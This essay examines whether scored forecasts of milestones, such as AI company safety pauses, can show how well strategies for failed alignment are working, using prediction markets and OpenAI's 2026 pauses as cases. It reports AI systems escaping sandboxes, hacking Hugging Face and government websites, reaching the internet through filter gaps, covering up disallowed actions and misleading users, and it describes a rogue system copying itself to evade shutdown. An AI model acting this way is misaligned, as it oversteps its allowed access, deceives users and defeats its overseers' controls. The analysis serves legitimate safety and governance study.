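# Using scored forecasts of intermediate milestones to judge strategies for a world where AI alignment fails

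## Why strategies for failed alignment lack feedback, and what a scored forecast could add

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that reliably pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Most technical work on the dangers of advanced AI serves that effort, but a smaller body of work considers what to do if it fails. A failure world is a future in which powerful AI systems turn out misaligned despite efforts to align them, and a failure-world strategy is work that is valuable mainly in such a future. Examples include stopping the training of stronger models, cutting power to the chips running a rogue system, and preparing ministries for the emergency. The field is young. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists about ten related reports, all from 2025 and 2026, and finds that the rest of the literature is almost exclusively about alignment and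 prevention.

People who fund or carry out such strategies rarely find out whether they were right. An alignment researcher can train and test a model and often see within weeks whether a technique changed its behaviour, but someone who writes a shutdown plan has no rogue AI to test it on. One proposed substitute is to forecast milestones and score the forecasts when their dates arrive. Milestones are observable events or levels that precede the final outcome and should bear on it, such as a company halting a training run, a new law, a successful shutdown drill or a year's count of AI incidents. It is still an open question whether such scores would help people judge these strategies, and how easily interested parties could game them.

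### Three strategies and the missing test

A training pause is a halt to the training of more capable models, whether by one company or by many states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a pause by treaty that would stop dangerous advances in capability, keep today's safe applications in use, and last until development can go on without catastrophic risk. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax", and OpenAI's Sam Altman argued that companies would pace themselves. The case for a pause depends on alignment being hard enough to fail, because if alignment is easy, a pause mostly delays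 benefits.

Compute shutdown means stopping the chips that AI systems run on, in one company, one country or worldwide. The smallest version is a switch in a data center. At the largest scale, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised "tool" AI deployed against the rogue system. Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND, told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering how effective they would be. Commercial models already run across several data centers, so a rogue system could copy itself to other servers before anyone shut down the first data center. Gruetzemacher sorts measures against a hostile system into three classes by severity. The mildest covers closer monitoring and isolation of particular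 machines. The middle class splits or closes networks and denies the system its computing power. The most extreme shuts down power and production, accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent extinction. Even then, dormant copies on scattered devices could restart once the power returns.

Emergency planning prepares governments and companies to notice a loss of control over AI, decide who gives orders, and keep society running. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework for this planning. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, according to The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Officials have also begun to rehearse their responses. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe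 on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which fifteen to twenty senior officials played Cabinet members facing a simulated crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a US exercise in which a mock National Security Council committee had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

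Rehearsals give some feedback. A mock cabinet can discover that no minister has the authority to close a data center. But the adversary in a rehearsal follows a script that people wrote, and nobody knows whether a real system would behave the same way. A full-scale trial would do much of the damage that the strategy is meant to limit. Gruetzemacher warns, for example, that losing the power grid could directly affect life-support equipment for billions of people. A smaller trial, in which an operator cuts power to one cooperative data center, would teach the operator a good deal about breakers and staff but little about a system that has hidden copies of itself elsewhere.

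Waiting to see what happens will not show whether a strategy works either, because events cannot be rerun under a different one. Suppose governments adopt a shutdown plan and no catastrophe follows. The plan may have worked, alignment may have been easier than people feared, or the dangerous system may not exist yet. If catastrophe does follow, people learn that the plan failed too late to use the lesson. They may not even know which kind of scenario they are in. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

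### The argument for quick feedback

The same statement argues for putting experimental research first. "Constantly iterating against a source of 'ground truth' is usually crucial for scientific progress," Anthropic wrote, and for AI safety the ground truth comes mostly from training and testing models. The range of possible systems, failures and remedies is too large to explore by reasoning alone. People who try will focus on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do.

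Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, uses this to argue against one failure-world strategy, a pause in AI development. Belrose argues that nobody gets a complex system right on the first try, so safety depends on a feedback loop of evaluating what the system does, choosing a correction, intervening and evaluating again. A pause breaks this loop by limiting researchers to models they can already align. As evidence, Belrose cites the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and spent their time on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led the theoretical work, later said that its efforts had failed. Belrose also points out that pessimists agree that safety depends on feedback. Eliezer Yudkowsky locates nearly all the danger in having to succeed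 on the "first sufficiently-critical try", when the feedback loop is missing.

Belrose's argument has since lost some force. GPT-4 was the leading model when Belrose wrote, and a pause at that level would have left researchers with only relatively harmless models to study. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other systems have since aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, so a pause today would leave plenty to study. The argument also applies only to strategies that stop experiments, and an emergency plan that a government holds in reserve does not interrupt research.

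Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, offers a more practical version. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes how the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a network's internal activity into components that people can interpret. The team improved the technical measures of how faithfully the components reproduced that activity, but could not say what the improvement meant. It learned more from concrete tasks. For instance, the researchers had predicted that a classifier built on these components would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but the classifier mostly did not. They now recommend that every project adopt a proxy task, an objective task that gives empirical feedback and tracks the project's real goal, which they call its North Star. They consider a proxy good if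 success on it would make them believe they had moved toward that goal.

These premises could easily lead to the conclusion that the next researcher or dollar would do more good in experimental alignment work, because work that gets no feedback from its results tends to drift and failure-world strategies get none. None of these texts draws that conclusion outright. Belrose comes closest, but only about pauses. Anthropic stops well short of it, since its statement gives the company a role in two failure-world strategies. In a pessimistic scenario, the company would sound the alarm so that institutions can prevent the development of dangerous AI, and in a nearly pessimistic one, it would perhaps help halt progress for a time.

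The rule also leaves out how much an activity is worth, so anyone who ranks work by speed of feedback alone will neglect whatever is slow and important. Quick feedback can also mislead. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of the DeepMind proposal, raises Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it. Here, that means the harder a team works on a proxy task, the more likely the task is to drift from its North Star. Richard Ngo, commenting under the DeepMind post, complained that most of the field was already doing this with the subgoal of writing persuasive memos for politicians. Experimental alignment research gets better feedback than a shutdown plan does, but it also relies on proxies.

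Some people who work on policy see the lack of feedback as a reason to act. *Best practices already exist* (2026) argues that transparency, incident reporting and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) also produce the data that would show whether current measures suffice. On this view, nobody can learn that these measures are inadequate until companies carry them out. *The key bottleneck for effective AI governance* (2026), which draws on more than ninety conversations with professionals, also identifies a lack of feedback loops between technical research and legislation, and recommends a direct channel between the two.

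Scored milestones are another response to this lack of feedback, serving as proxy tasks for work that can't be tested by experiment. Some grantmakers already do something similar. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, explains that staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, attach probabilities to grant outcomes, such as "I'm 70% confident the grantee will achieve milestone #1 within 1 year", and check them later. Unlike a list of achievements, these forecasts record how likely each outcome seemed beforehand. If informed people gave a law a 95% chance before a campaign group started work, its passage is little evidence that the group helped, but if they gave it 5%, it is worth investigating why the law passed.

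### Questions, prices and scores

A forecasting question specifies an event, a deadline, and written criteria for deciding whether the event occurred. Resolution is the ruling, under those criteria, that the answer is Yes, No, or a particular value. That ruling depends heavily on the question's wording. For example, "Will a leading AI company pause for safety?" needs a list of companies or a rule for which ones count as leading, a minimum length for the pause, and a way to distinguish a safety pause from a technical failure that the company presents as one.

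Some platforms, such as Metaculus, collect probabilities from many people and publish a combined forecast. A prediction market instead derives a probability from trading. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, and it trades at 30 cents. A trader who thinks the event is 40% likely expects to gain 10 cents per contract and buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks it is 20% likely sells, which pushes the price down. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances, and observers read it as a probability. It is only a rough estimate when few people trade, or when the payout is so far off that traders would rather invest elsewhere.

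The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better, with zero being perfect, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score for several questions is the average of the scores for each one. Suppose two forecasters, Ada and Ben, answer three invented questions about the coming year, one for each kind of strategy.

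| Question | Result | Ada | Ada's score | Ben | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a leading AI company halt a training run for safety? | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.81 |
| Will a government complete a drill that shuts down a large AI cluster? | No | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Will a legislature require a loss-of-control emergency plan? | No | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Average | | | 0.097 | | 0.272 |

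Ben's forecasts were on the right side of 50% for two of the three questions, but he still scored worse than someone who answered 50% to every question, because squaring the errors makes a confident mistake count heavily. If the company had not halted its run, Ben would have averaged 0.005 and Ada 0.163. One event reverses the ranking, so three questions are far too few to show who forecasts well.

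Squaring the error also encourages honest forecasts. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p, the forecaster should expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when p equals q, so a forecaster who cares only about the score does best by reporting an honest belief. That guarantee fails once the forecaster also cares what other people do with the number.

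### What a good score leaves open

Ada's 0.097 is a fact about Ada. It contains nothing about whether the people who campaigned for a pause brought the pause about, or whether the pause made anyone safer. The two kinds of success can come apart completely: an adviser who gives a shutdown bill a 5% chance and watches it die earns an excellent score from a strategy that failed. Judging the strategy means asking whether it moved the milestone and whether the milestone matters. A scored forecast therefore says something about a failure-world strategy only if three links hold:

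- The action moves the milestone.
- The milestone bears on the outcome.
- The forecast and its resolution are accurate.

Suppose that a campaign affects the risk of catastrophe only by making a binding pause more likely. Its effect on the risk is then the change in the chance of a pause multiplied by the difference a pause makes to the risk. If the campaign raises the chance of a pause from 4% to 6%, and a pause would cut the risk from 20% to 15%, the campaign cuts the risk by 0.02 × 0.05, or a tenth of a percentage point. Whether that is worth funding depends on how much the campaign costs.

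Scoring can test some of these factors better than others. The 4% and the 6% are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another event happens or somebody takes an action. Only one of them can be scored, depending on whether the campaign runs, so the gap between them, which is what a funder is paying for, remains an estimate. The 20% and the 15% concern catastrophe itself and can't be scored in time to correct them. A milestone therefore resembles what medical researchers call a surrogate, an early measure that replaces a final outcome too slow or impossible to observe. A long record of accurate forecasts strengthens the link about accuracy but not the other two.

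### Wentworth and Sempere on asking useful questions

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, looked for forecasts that would help with daily decisions and found almost none. *How To Make Prediction Markets Useful For Alignment Work* (Wentworth, 2022) lists what such a researcher would like to know: which recent papers will look correct and valuable in a year or two, whether a given piece of mathematics will ever apply to real systems, and whether somebody else will prove a conjecture if Wentworth drops it. Manifold, a site where users trade mostly in play money, instead had a great many versions of the question of when AI would reach some capability. Wentworth advised question writers to imagine a researcher's or grantmaker's working day and ask which predictions would change it, and added that "yet another operationalization of timelines" was very likely the wrong answer.

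Wentworth defended this view in the comments. When a reader worried about the quality of forecasts on Metaculus, Wentworth replied that the bottleneck was not yet good answers but relevant questions. A Manifold employee suggested several markets, including one on total spending on alignment. These were more relevant but would not have changed any plan, and Wentworth already had a fair sense of how much money was available. Wentworth thought it would help if a researcher committed to ranking the importance of several research programmes in a few years' time and opened markets on that ranking now. One reader soon did so. This approach lets people bet on questions that no public record will settle. The questions are more relevant, but there is less reason to trust the forecasts' accuracy because the markets resolve according to one person's later opinion.

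In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, describes the same fault from the forecasters' side. Sempere observes that modern forecasting research was originally meant to improve intelligence reports, which feed decisions, whereas a Metaculus tournament on AI opened with a question about how many papers on language processing would appear over nine years. Sempere suggests asking whether funders will renew their grants to particular safety organisations, or how Open Philanthropy will judge its own grants in the field, but adds that these might be worse as forecasting questions. Precise questions are hard to write in this field. Samotsvety's Misha Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of human-level AI, and the forecasters had to define "leading lab" by the size of a company's training runs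 relative to the largest ever, which works only while someone keeps public records of those sizes.

Long-range questions also give forecasters few chances to predict, check the result and improve. Old forecasts are a poor substitute for that practice. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) found past exercises hard to learn from, partly because the forecasts were often too vague to judge. Habits that score well in the short run may also mislead. Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, a forecaster who says 0% has the better record each year. The Brier score, where lower is better, does little to correct this. Over fifty years with one catastrophe, the forecaster who said 2% averages 0.0196 and the one who said 0% averages 0.0200, a difference too small for a funder to notice. Many failure-world milestones are similar,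 with one important event after a long period in which nothing happens, and Ben's low forecasts would look accurate for most of that time.

Sempere also notes that questions about catastrophe resolve too late, and that the stakes distort them because a reward for correctly predicting unimaginable wealth is worth little to people who are about to have it. A frightening forecast may also lead people to take measures that prove it wrong. Asking for the probability if nobody takes measures avoids this problem, but that question cannot resolve once somebody acts.

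The remaining option is a compromise that Sempere calls a Faustian bargain. Forecasters answer many short-term and long-term questions, and once the short-term ones resolve, whoever did best on them gets most weight on the long-term ones. Sempere offers this without much enthusiasm, arguing that books, think-tank reports and deference to famous thinkers have no better record. The evidence on long-range accuracy is mixed. Philip Tetlock's early studies found that expert predictions fell toward chance at about five years, while later work on slow-moving political variables found a Brier score of 0.07 at twenty-five years. On AI, Sempere also notes that forecasters with good short-term records disagree. Samotsvety expected relatively dramatic change from AI, while the forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute picked for its study of existential risk were more sceptical. Both groups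 had qualified through short-term accuracy, so a funder who accepted the bargain would still have to choose between them on other grounds.

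## The market on whether an AI company would pause for safety

By the end of 2024, people could forecast on two websites whether a leading AI company would pause its work for safety reasons. One company can pause without a law or a treaty, which is unusual among strategies for a world where alignment fails, so this milestone had some chance of happening soon. It happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI paused part of its training, and OpenAI paused again in September. Forecasters had thought such a pause unlikely. The two sites had worded their questions so differently that the same pause could count on one and not on the other.

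### Two questions about one event

The narrower question was Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024). It opened on 1 March 2024 and would resolve Yes if one of the three companies announced before 2026 that it was "pausing all training runs above a certain size" for safety reasons. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a play-money copy that follows the Metaculus resolution, adds that "The length of the pause does not matter." A one-day pause would therefore have counted if announced, but without an announcement even a year-long pause would not have.

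In October 2024 the 82 people forecasting on Metaculus put the chance of a pause at 5%. By January 2025 their median forecast was 4%, and a minority with much higher estimates pulled the mean up to 6.7%. By autumn 2025, with no pause and little time left, the Metaculus forecast had fallen to 0.1%. The play-money price on Manifold fell too, from 12% to 4%, while the number of traders rose only from 57 to 59.

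Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade such contracts for real money, asked a much broader question. Under the full terms, set out in Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, the contract pays $1 if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has "paused development or training on any model" or "any other AI research, for safety reasons". The terms set no minimum size or length for the pause, and the company need not announce it. The market opened on 19 December 2024 and has a deadline of 1 January 2027, according to a February 2026 copy of the trading page preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*.

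Hardly anyone traded this market. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* showed a price of 10% on 3 June 2026, with $4 traded in the previous 24 hours. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed 13% the same month, and one small order could account for the difference. Kalshi's own page gave a total volume of $27,258 in February, while ClearMarket gave about $5,000 in June, so ClearMarket must count differently. For comparison, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* mentions $6 million in a single market on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power.

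Kalshi's price was at least twice the Metaculus forecast, even though it covered a shorter period. A 5% chance spread evenly over the fourteen months that remained in October 2024 is a little over a third of a percent per month. A 10% chance spread over the seven months that remained in June 2026 is about 1.5% per month, roughly four times as much. The broader wording explains some of that difference, and the extra company and the state of AI by 2026 may explain some too. We can't tell from the two numbers how much each of these contributed, so the gap is poor evidence that Kalshi's traders and the Metaculus forecasters disagreed.

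Kalshi's traders may not have been pricing the event described in the contract. In January 2026 a user called quinz complained on the trading page that the question was weird, because companies "routinely pause development" and delay models over safety concerns. If so, the contract, read literally, might already have been due to pay. The price near 10% suggests traders had something narrower in mind, probably a pause prominent enough for Kalshi's staff to accept. The short rules on the trading page say The New York Times verifies the outcome, although the full terms also accept releases from the four companies. Longterm Wiki concludes that the market was effectively a bet on whether the newspaper would publish a certain type of article.

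### What OpenAI paused

In July 2026 an OpenAI system broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused any use of its strongest models in its research clusters where the model could execute code or use tools with internet access. A separate concern arose on 7 August, when Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI defines that level as the ability to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. The company slowed work on Astra and paused internal activities that didn't meet its stricter security rules.

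On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced what most people would call a pause. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. During that time it hardened its research environments, tested them with its own attacks, and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs went ahead to gather evidence about how the models behaved. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety. The company described the two weeks in the past tense and, as TechSpot points out, never said when the slowdown had begun.

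The second pause was wider. On 20 September, an agent in a training run that should have had no access to the live internet found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run by hand after an automatic stop failed. It later paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. (Inference means running a trained model.) Before resuming, the company required confirmation that it had closed the gap and further attempts by its own testers to break the system. It resumed on 1 October with internet access barred for frontier training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. The wider pause lasted at most eleven days.

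By then the Metaculus question had been closed for nine months. It almost certainly resolved No, because OpenAI's first pause came in 2026 and there is no sign that DeepMind or Anthropic announced one earlier. The ruling is hard to find, however.

Kalshi's ruling matters more, but no readily available source records how or when Kalshi settled the contract, or any price after mid-June 2026. The contract expires early if a qualifying event occurs, so a Yes ruling should have closed it during the summer. Without later prices, outsiders can't tell whether the price rose after the July hack, after the finding about Astra, after the August announcement, or not at all before the contract closed.

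### How the wordings sort the events

A third question shows how much the criteria matter. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* stood at 25% with three traders. It requires a company worth more than $100 billion, or with revenue above $50 billion, to name safety as "the primary reason" for a concrete step, and a delayed release counts. The table applies all three wordings to OpenAI's actions in 2026, assuming that each question was still open and that OpenAI's valuation counts toward the third question's size requirement.

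| OpenAI's action | Metaculus wording | Kalshi wording | Manifold's broader wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| July: pauses internal access to a model built for long tasks | No | Arguable | Arguable |
| Early August: slows Astra and pauses work that misses security rules | No | Yes | Probably yes |
| August: pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | Probably no | Yes | Yes |
| September: pauses all training of its most capable models | Probably yes | Yes | Yes |
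| Late September: scraps the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Doubtful | Probably yes |

The July entry comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes new kinds of failure that the company's usual tests had missed. Pausing staff access to a model does not pause training, but a trader could try to argue that it interrupted "any other AI research".

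The August pause fits the Metaculus wording badly. OpenAI chose what to stop by the type of training and the purpose of the model, whereas the question requires a limit based on size. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold, which is closer to a size limit but does not halt every run above some threshold. In September, OpenAI wrote that the pause "did not halt all research". The September pause covered all training of the most capable models. Capability is not the same as size, but the most capable models are usually among the largest, so a reasonable judge would probably have accepted this pause.

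So the date of "the first safety pause" could be July, August or September 2026, depending on how the question is worded. An older question fits the slowdown on Astra better. In *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked whether a company would pause any model because it had detected dangerous capabilities. The question resolved No for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in January 2025, nineteen months before the slowdown.

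A funder would learn more from a set of graded questions than from any one of these. The set could cover pauses of a week, a month and six months, first by one company and then by two or more. OpenAI's pauses would satisfy only the lowest of these grades, and a funder could quickly see how far they fell short of the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose.

### What one Yes says about the forecasters

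Suppose Kalshi ruled Yes, as its terms seem to require. A forecast of 10% then gets a Brier score of 0.81, as Ben's did in the invented example, and a forecast of 13% gets 0.76. A Metaculus forecaster who said 5% in October 2024 scored 0.0025 when the question there resolved No. The same person could have made both forecasts from the same view of the AI industry, and would look excellent on Metaculus and terrible on Kalshi.

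A forecaster with good judgement can still score badly on one question. If a forecaster's 10% estimates are right, one in ten of those events will still happen, and the forecaster will score 0.81 each time one does. The average over many such questions would be 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.09. It takes a long record to distinguish this forecaster from one whose "10%" events happen 20% of the time. Over fifty independent questions, which is more than the AI industry produces about safety pauses, the first should see about five Yes results and the second about ten. Chance alone will often shift either count by two or three.

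The result still gives some reason to pay a little more attention to anyone who had argued for a 30% chance, since a Yes is three times as likely if the true chance was 30% as if it was 10%. But the score of 0.81 also depends on using the June price, which came before the hack and the finding about Astra. An attentive trader would have raised the estimate on 7 August and scored far better from then on. With $4 traded in a day, it is also hard to say whose forecast the June price was.

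People still draw large conclusions from single results. *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how Kalshi and its rival Polymarket gained a reputation for being nearly infallible after a run of correct calls, then damaged it by getting one Democratic primary wrong in August. Even when a market's 90% forecasts are well calibrated, about one in ten of those favourites will lose.

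### Did pause advocacy bring the pause about?

OpenAI did not list advocacy among its reasons for pausing, although a campaign that had spent years asking AI companies to pause could point to August 2026 as a success. The company named two developments, the Hugging Face hack and the evidence about Astra, and added that its rapid internal progress had made stronger safeguards more urgent. It was not entirely consistent about how much the hack mattered. In August it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Fortune reported, but in its September statement it presented the pause as following from the hack.

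OpenAI had also committed in advance, in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, to having enough safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, whether or not it plans to release the model. Fortune interprets this as a commitment to pause at that point. On that reading, OpenAI paused because a test result came close enough to trigger a rule it had written more than a year earlier.

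There were other pressures too. TechSpot raised the question of how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders influenced the August decision. By late September, OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit from Florida and had apologised to Australia because its models had entered government websites without authorisation, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). Commercial motives are harder to rule out. When the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had misled users about its actions, Altman called the decision part of the "normal course" of business, according to the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

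A funder can estimate how strongly a Yes suggests that campaigning helped, and the evidence is weaker when other causes already made a pause likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of campaigning either raised the chance of a pause from 10% to 15% or had no effect, and that the funder thinks these equally likely. With no further information, a Yes raises the probability that campaigning helped from 50% to 60%, since 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.10) = 0.6. Now suppose the funder learns that the company had suffered a serious incident and found a dangerous capability, and that these alone made a pause 90% likely. If campaigning could have raised that only to 92%, the same Yes raises the probability that it helped from 50% to about 50.5%.

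Comparing companies might help identify the cause, because advocates addressed them all. Anthropic did not pause in August. It argued that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. This is some evidence against advocacy as the cause of OpenAI's pause, since a general campaign should have moved both companies. Incidents alone do not explain the difference either, because models from Anthropic, Google and Meta had also entered other companies' systems during tests. OpenAI also had the finding about Astra, which fits the explanation based on its framework, but four companies are too few to settle the matter.

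In an earlier conditional question on Metaculus, 28 forecasters gave a 3% chance that a company would pause training over a dangerous capability if a language model passed a test of dangerous autonomy before 2025, and a 1% chance if none did. No model passed, so Metaculus scored only the 1% forecast and annulled the 3% forecast, the half of the question that would have been useful in August 2026.

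Advocates may still deserve credit for earlier influence. OpenAI first wrote its framework in 2023, when many of the dangers in it were theoretical, and people who argued for such commitments may have influenced it. By September 2026 OpenAI was also promising to press for international rules on when development should "slow or stop". If advocacy works this way, the milestone to forecast was the adoption of the rule, and it matters whether the company would have adopted it anyway. The events of August are instead evidence about whether a rule written years in advance holds when following it is expensive. OpenAI said that the new security standards had brought great cost and delays to its research, so the pause is a modest point in favour of written commitments.

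OpenAI's pause did not necessarily make anyone safer. The company spent the two weeks testing and hardening its research environments, but about a month after it announced this, an agent got through a gap in the network filters, though the monitoring raised an alert. GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale in the meantime. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge, quoted by tbreak, called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release" and asked whether voluntary measures work without government oversight. A short pause that fixes specific faults can be worthwhile, but it is much more limited than the pause that advocates hope would prevent a catastrophe.

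### What the ban on insiders hides

A busier market might have helped with the problem of assigning credit. If the price had jumped within hours of the Hugging Face news and stayed flat through every open letter and protest, that would have been decent evidence about what influences companies. People inside OpenAI were best placed to make the price informative, but Kalshi does not let them trade. Its rules exclude anyone with important non-public information, as well as all employees of any "Source Agency", a term that covers all four AI companies and The New York Times.

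Staff at OpenAI knew about the August pause before the public did, and some knew the preliminary results on Astra even earlier. Their trades could have given governments or rival companies days or weeks of warning. Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who want information, since it should only make prices more accurate. *A Manifold Market "Leaked" the AI Extinction Statement* describes an earlier case in which AI researchers revealed information about a public statement on extinction risk on a play-money market more than a week before its release, and the statement's organisers asked Manifold to delete the market.

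Kalshi has good reasons for the ban. A White House teleprompter operator made more than $100,000 there by betting on the president's speeches, according to CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order*. The CFTC, the agency that regulates these exchanges, warned of a heightened risk of manipulation when a contract depends on one person's conduct. A contract on a safety pause has the same weakness, because a few executives decide whether the pause happens. In a related case, Kalshi dropped contracts on flight cancellations, which airline staff could cause, before the contracts launched (Roberts, 2026, *Kalshi hits pause on flight cancellation contracts*). Outsiders may also refuse to trade if they expect to lose to people who know the outcome.

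The lack of traders probably limited what this market could reveal more than the ban did. So little money was at stake that a few dollars could move the price, and even an honest insider's trade would have looked like noise. A trade also doesn't show the trader's reasons. A jump on 5 August would have shown that somebody expected a pause, but not whether the cause was a test result, the hack or a meeting with campaigners. A company could supply that information more directly by asking its safety staff for sealed forecasts, with reasons, and publishing them once the decision was public. This would give no early warning and earn nobody any money, but it would leave a dated record of what the people closest to the decision thought was influencing it.

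## Questions on company safety practices from 2023 to 2026, and how they resolved

Pauses are rare, but AI companies routinely make other decisions about safety, such as whether to keep a safety team or let outsiders test a model, so forecasters have had more chances to test their predictions about those. Some of their questions are based on a list that Arb Research, a small consultancy, wrote in 2023 for Open Philanthropy, which wanted more accurate models of future AI progress. Will Aldred, an analyst at Metaculus, then adapted part of the list into the site's Future of AI question series.

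### How Arb sorted its questions

The list, *AI safety forecasting questions*, contains hundreds of items, each rated from one to three stars for importance. Arb also labelled most of the three-star items by how they could be used. Some suited a forecasting tournament. Others looked like forecasting questions but would be impossible or too difficult to resolve, and Arb suggested paying a group such as Samotsvety to forecast them anyway. The other labelled items needed a rough calculation, a research project or data collection. Arb called the line between resolvable and unresolvable questions "fairly arbitrary", because Metaculus requires rigorous criteria and Manifold accepts almost anything.

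More than forty questions each cover one practice from a survey of governance at AI labs. For example, Arb asked what proportion of leading labs would test for power-seeking behaviour before deploying a model.

Two pairs of questions show that Arb's labels depended on whether the answer would be public. Arb asked how many labs would have let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities, examine a model before its commercial release, and labelled the question unresolvable. It then asked how many labs would "publicly be known" to have done so, and labelled that question fit for a tournament. Similarly, it labelled a question about a de facto agreement among US labs to limit the size of training runs unresolvable, but one about a public agreement resolvable. The public versions give a judge something to look up, but they track what labs disclose rather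 than what they do, so a lab that gave the center access without disclosing it would not be counted.

### The resolution council

For vaguer questions, Arb proposed a resolution council, a panel that would give its best judgement on the resolution date. One such question was whether anyone could systematically predict, from interpretability alone, that a model costing more than $10 million to train would misbehave. The council would decide what counted as an interpretability method.

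Before the list existed, a group of AI researchers had offered to rule on questions for any forecasting project. The group would have at least five members, decide Yes-or-No questions by majority vote, and keep a public record of its verdicts to guide later ones. Its organisers wanted to ask about things that might be possible but that nobody had bothered to do. For example, someone might have predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program could reach superhuman level at the board game Othello by playing only against itself. The methods probably existed by 2020, but if nobody had built the program, a strict judge would have to rule No, while the group could rule that the prediction was right.

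A council is least helpful for the questions with the highest stakes. Arb wanted to know how much risk of an AI takeover would come from the first training run at least ten times larger than GPT-4's. Arb noted that a council could rule on this, but its members would not necessarily know more than the forecasters did. Forecasters would then be predicting the council's opinion, and they could score well by correctly predicting a mistaken ruling.

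Metaculus had little room for such a panel. It tells question writers that only its own staff can resolve questions, and it generally rejects any question that would take staff more than about fifteen minutes. Staff do sometimes rule on vague wording. In *Will top institutions participating in the UK’s global AI Safety Summit*, 43 people forecast whether participants would make "concrete and meaningful commitments", and staff ruled No. A different judge might have counted the safety policies that several developers had published before the summit. The ruling does not show whether staff found the commitments too vague or too minor.

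### The forecasts and the results

The table uses the earliest dated crowd forecast for each question. It would be fairer to compare forecasts made the same length of time before each deadline, such as a year, but the surviving record has too many gaps.

| Question | Crowd forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a leading lab have no internal safety team in 2026? | 64% (September 2025) | Yes | 0.13 |
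| Will three frontier labs jointly commit to constrain capabilities before 2026? | 10% (June 2025) | No | 0.01 |
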